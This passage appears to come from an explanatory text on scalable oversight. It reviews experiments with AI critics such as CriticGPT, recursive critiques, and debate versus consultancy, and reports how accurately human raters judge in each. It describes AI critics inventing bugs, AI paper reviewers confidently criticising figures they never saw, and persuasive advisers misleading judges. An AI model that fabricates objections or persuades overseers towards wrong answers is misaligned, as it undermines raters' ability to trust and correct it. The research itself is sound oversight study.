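Critics also make false accusations, which take about as long to check as true ones. If a critic objects to four claims in a correct answer, the rater spends two minutes checking them and finds nothing wrong. The rater may also believe a false accusation. If that happens 20% of the time, there is a 59% chance (1 − 0.8⁴) that the rater believes at least one of the four and marks the correct answer down.

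### Critiques of summaries

OpenAI tested AI critiques in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022). Raters read a short summary of one aspect of a longer text and listed as many faults as they could, with no time limit. Some also saw up to eight critiques written by a language model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore.

Some of the summaries contained a flaw that their writers had planted and tried to hide. Raters found 27% of these flaws without help and 45% with the critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

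The writers of the misleading summaries also judged whether the raters' critiques were valid. With help, raters made more critiques, but about the same share were valid (71%, compared with 73% without help). The average number of valid critiques per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96. These figures imply that invalid critiques also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary.

Raters used the critiques to list more faults and took no less time. The critiques also made raters harsher, lowering the average score for model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7. A lower score for one summary does not show which of two summaries a rater would prefer. Saunders and colleagues dropped an early version of the experiment that used comparisons because it was harder to work with. Their results concern finding flaws and do not measure a cue effect.

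An AI critique can help raters only with the flaws it points out. Saunders and colleagues found signs that their models could sometimes detect a poor summary without producing a critique that explained why it was poor.

### Bugs in programs

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) moved from summaries to programs that ChatGPT had written for its users. They trained CriticGPT to quote parts of a program and comment on what is wrong with each.

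Training a critic with human ratings has the usual problem that raters may not know whether a critique is right. The researchers reduced this problem by having contractors plant bugs in ChatGPT's programs. After adding a bug, the contractor described it as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the bugs subtler. The same contractor then compared several critiques of the program and could easily see which had caught the bug. The researchers trained the critic on these ratings with RLHF. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse in automated tests.

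For comparison, other contractors reviewed programs without help. They had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but CriticGPT caught many more of the planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, and partly to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs.

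The researchers also used programs with naturally occurring errors that raters had already caught during ordinary labelling. On these programs, contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred the model's to a person's in 63% of cases. That figure is based on preference labels, so a surface cue could have influenced it, and McAleese and colleagues note that style affects such preferences. The number of planted bugs caught is better evidence, because a critique that missed the bug should not count as a catch, however well written it is.

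### Answers that raters had called flawless

CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which did not involve programming. When it reported a problem, contractors rechecked the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, they said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

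The fourfold difference overstates how much the critiques improved people's judgment. The 24% covers only answers in which the critic had reported a problem, so those answers may have been worse to begin with. Some contractors may also have accepted reported problems that weren't real. But picking out suspicious answers for a second look is still useful, even if reviewers find nothing serious in about three-quarters of them.

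### Catching more bugs and inventing more

Longer critiques caught more bugs but also contained more nitpicks and invented bugs. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance by generating several critiques and choosing among them with a bonus for each passage a critique commented on. With a larger bonus, they selected longer critiques.

On the naturally occurring bugs, contractors working alone wrote the least comprehensive reviews and made the fewest false or trivial complaints. CriticGPT alone was more comprehensive but made many more such complaints. In the combined condition, contractors started with CriticGPT's comments already filled in and could delete, edit or add to them. Their reviews were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's, with fewer false or trivial complaints, though still more than contractors made alone. At a similar level of comprehensiveness, the combination made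 fewer such complaints than CriticGPT did at any length setting.

The researchers do not know which balance would produce the best labels. An invented example shows why the best balance depends on the rater. Half of the answers contain one error. A short critique contains one accusation and names the error in 50% of the wrong answers, while a long one contains four accusations and names it in 80%. Raters accept a true accusation 90% of the time and call an answer wrong if they accept any accusation. The table shows the share of answers they judge correctly.

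| Chance of accepting a false accusation | One accusation | Four accusations |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 71% | 79% |
| 20% | 68% | 64% |

Longer critiques help raters who are good at rejecting false accusations and harm those who are not. A short deadline could move raters from the first group to the second, so a developer who adds a critic may also need to give raters more time.

Newer models still make false criticisms. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, includes three cases in which the AI reviewers confidently criticised details of figures they had never received. Reviews by several recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, also resembled human reviewers' mistaken criticisms more closely than other human reviews did. A rater can dismiss a false complaint about a figure by looking at the figure, but may need an expert to refute a mistaken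 objection to a statistical method.

### Letting the other side reply

When a critique wrongly claims an error, another critic can answer it. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) asked people to judge critiques of critiques. On one English exam, this took them about 15 minutes, compared with 22 minutes to answer the questions themselves. On mathematics problems with one small model, their accuracy rose only from 53% when judging answers to 56% when judging critiques.

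In a debate, two copies of a model defend opposite answers, and each can attack the other's arguments. A person then judges which answer is right. Researchers usually compare this with consultancy, in which a single adviser defends an answer that is wrong half the time. This is a harsher test than ordinary use, because ordinary assistants don't argue for wrong answers that often.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent experiment with human judges. Claude Opus 4.5 argued about scientific and technical developments that few people know well. Judges first chose between two statements, then read three turns of up to 100 words from each side and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

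Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after consultancy. The rise was statistically significant, but the debate group started below 50%, so replacing their first answers with coin tosses would have raised their accuracy by almost 9 points on average. The percentages fit a group of 92 judges, 53 of whom were right after the debate, and coin tosses could produce that result fairly often.

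A second group of judges provides more support. Their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after they read the debate, although the rise was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Discussing the debate together afterwards did not improve their accuracy. Taking a majority vote of their independent verdicts did better, and these group decisions were correct 62.5% of the time after the debate, compared with 43.1% before.

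*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after consultancy. Consultancy also tended to make judges more confident, whether or not they were right. Across claims about COVID-19 and climate change, the reported advantage of debate was 4 to 10 points.

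### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

Two earlier experiments used questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, the reading test by Pang and colleagues. The debaters could read the stories, but the judges could not.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) compared debate with consultancy, using people to argue in both, most of them from a university debating team. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancy, and debates were about a third shorter. When GPT-4 argued instead, the researchers found no difference between the two formats.

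There was no fixed time limit, but each extra round lowered the judge's score. If p is the probability that the judge finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue, the score was

$$S = \log_2 p - 0.05t$$

For a judge who was 80% sure of the right answer, another round of debate lowered the score as much as dropping to 77% confidence would. Judges were paid by the hour, so the score affected only their place on a leaderboard. Even so, in 33% of wrong verdicts the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or just after changing sides. In 46% of wrong verdicts, the debater defending the right answer had missed an important argument or piece of evidence.

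In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and kept the one that another model rated most persuasive. Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates, 78% after consultancy and 60% with no help. Each transcript had three rounds and at most 900 words, or under four minutes of reading at 250 words a minute. The researchers had trained 30 judges and kept the 21 who agreed best with others and gave the best explanations, so untrained raters might do worse.

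The table puts the four experiments together. The two figures in some cells are the starting accuracies of the consultancy and debate groups.

| Experiment | Without help | After consultancy | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| Khan and colleagues | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, COVID-19 | 61%, 63% | 60% | 70% |
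| Carro and colleagues | 51%, 41% | 49% | 58% |

Judges were 9 or 10 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy in all four experiments, though the gap in Carro and colleagues' experiment is small enough to be chance. The effect of a single adviser varied much more between experiments. Consultancy raised accuracy by about 18 to 24 points with the stories, even though the adviser defended a wrong answer half the time, but it did not raise accuracy with claims about the real world.

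### What verified quotations do

Verified quotations probably explain part of that difference. In both story experiments, debaters and advisers could quote the text, and the software marked each quotation that matched it word for word. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only the marked quotations. The marks let judges who could not see the story tell real lines from invented ones without effort, which they could not otherwise have done however long they spent.

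Quotations also reduced how much judges had to read. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a session averaged about 1,000 words and took about four minutes to read, while a whole story took roughly 20 minutes. The two sides together could reveal at most 1.8% of the story per round, on average.

A real quotation can still mislead when taken out of context, like the earlier one about bread lasting longer in the fridge. In a debate, the other side can point out that the page is about mould, but a judge with a single adviser has to suspect the omission and ask about it. Michael and colleagues attribute 52% of wrong verdicts after human consultancy to advisers who obscured the relevant evidence.

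Debates that include quotations do not always help judges. The short written debates by Parrish and colleagues also used extracts from QuALITY stories but did not help judges, who could search the passage themselves for a limited time. The story experiments also had more practised judges than Carro and colleagues did, and judges rarely had prior opinions about a fictional plot. A rater comparing medical answers has prior opinions and no single text that settles every claim, so results from real-world topics are a better guide to ordinary labelling.

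### Does persuasive style still work?

These accuracy figures do not show whether style influenced the judges. Word or character limits made the debates fairer by keeping debaters from winning by writing much more than their opponents, but they also left untested how judges would respond to a longer argument. To measure the effect of style, researchers would have to vary one side's style while keeping its claims and quotations the same.

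Khan and colleagues offer the closest evidence, although the relevant test used language models as judges. The judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as single advisers became more persuasive, because persuasion helped advisers with the wrong answer more than those with the right one. Having an opponent therefore seems to have protected the judges from being misled. But the researchers measured persuasiveness by how often an argument won, so a more persuasive argument may have had better evidence, a more confident tone or both.

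### Trusting the critic instead of the answer

AI critics and debaters also write fluent, confident text. A rater who believed the long proof about 221 because of its confident tone might believe a critique for the same reason, and the label would be no more reliable.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) found that people often defer to an assistant. In the first study, 192 people answered difficult questions on law, medicine and an invented language, then discussed them with an older language model that they knew was usually right. They moved strongly towards the model's answers and finished at 71% accuracy, below the model's 75%. In a second study, people searched the web to check a model's answers and became more confident in those answers, even when they were wrong.

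Half of the people in the first study also read arguments for both possible answers before the discussion. They moved less towards the model's answer and were more accurate on the questions it got wrong, but they did not improve significantly more overall than the other half. Seeing both sides can therefore make people trust the model less without making them better at telling which answer is right.

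Some evidence suggests that raters can resist a critic when its objections are specific. Contractors working with CriticGPT often deleted its comments, which left fewer invented bugs in their reviews. But they still reported more invented bugs than contractors who worked alone, so they did not catch all of the critic's mistakes.

Jain and colleagues tested whether an opposing view prevents the over-reliance they had seen with a single AI fact-check. They showed raters two complete fact-checks of a sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters no longer did worse than unassisted people when the AI's own verdict was wrong, but they also did no better than unassisted people when it was right. They were significantly less accurate overall than raters who saw only search results and quotations. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the two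 fact-checks.
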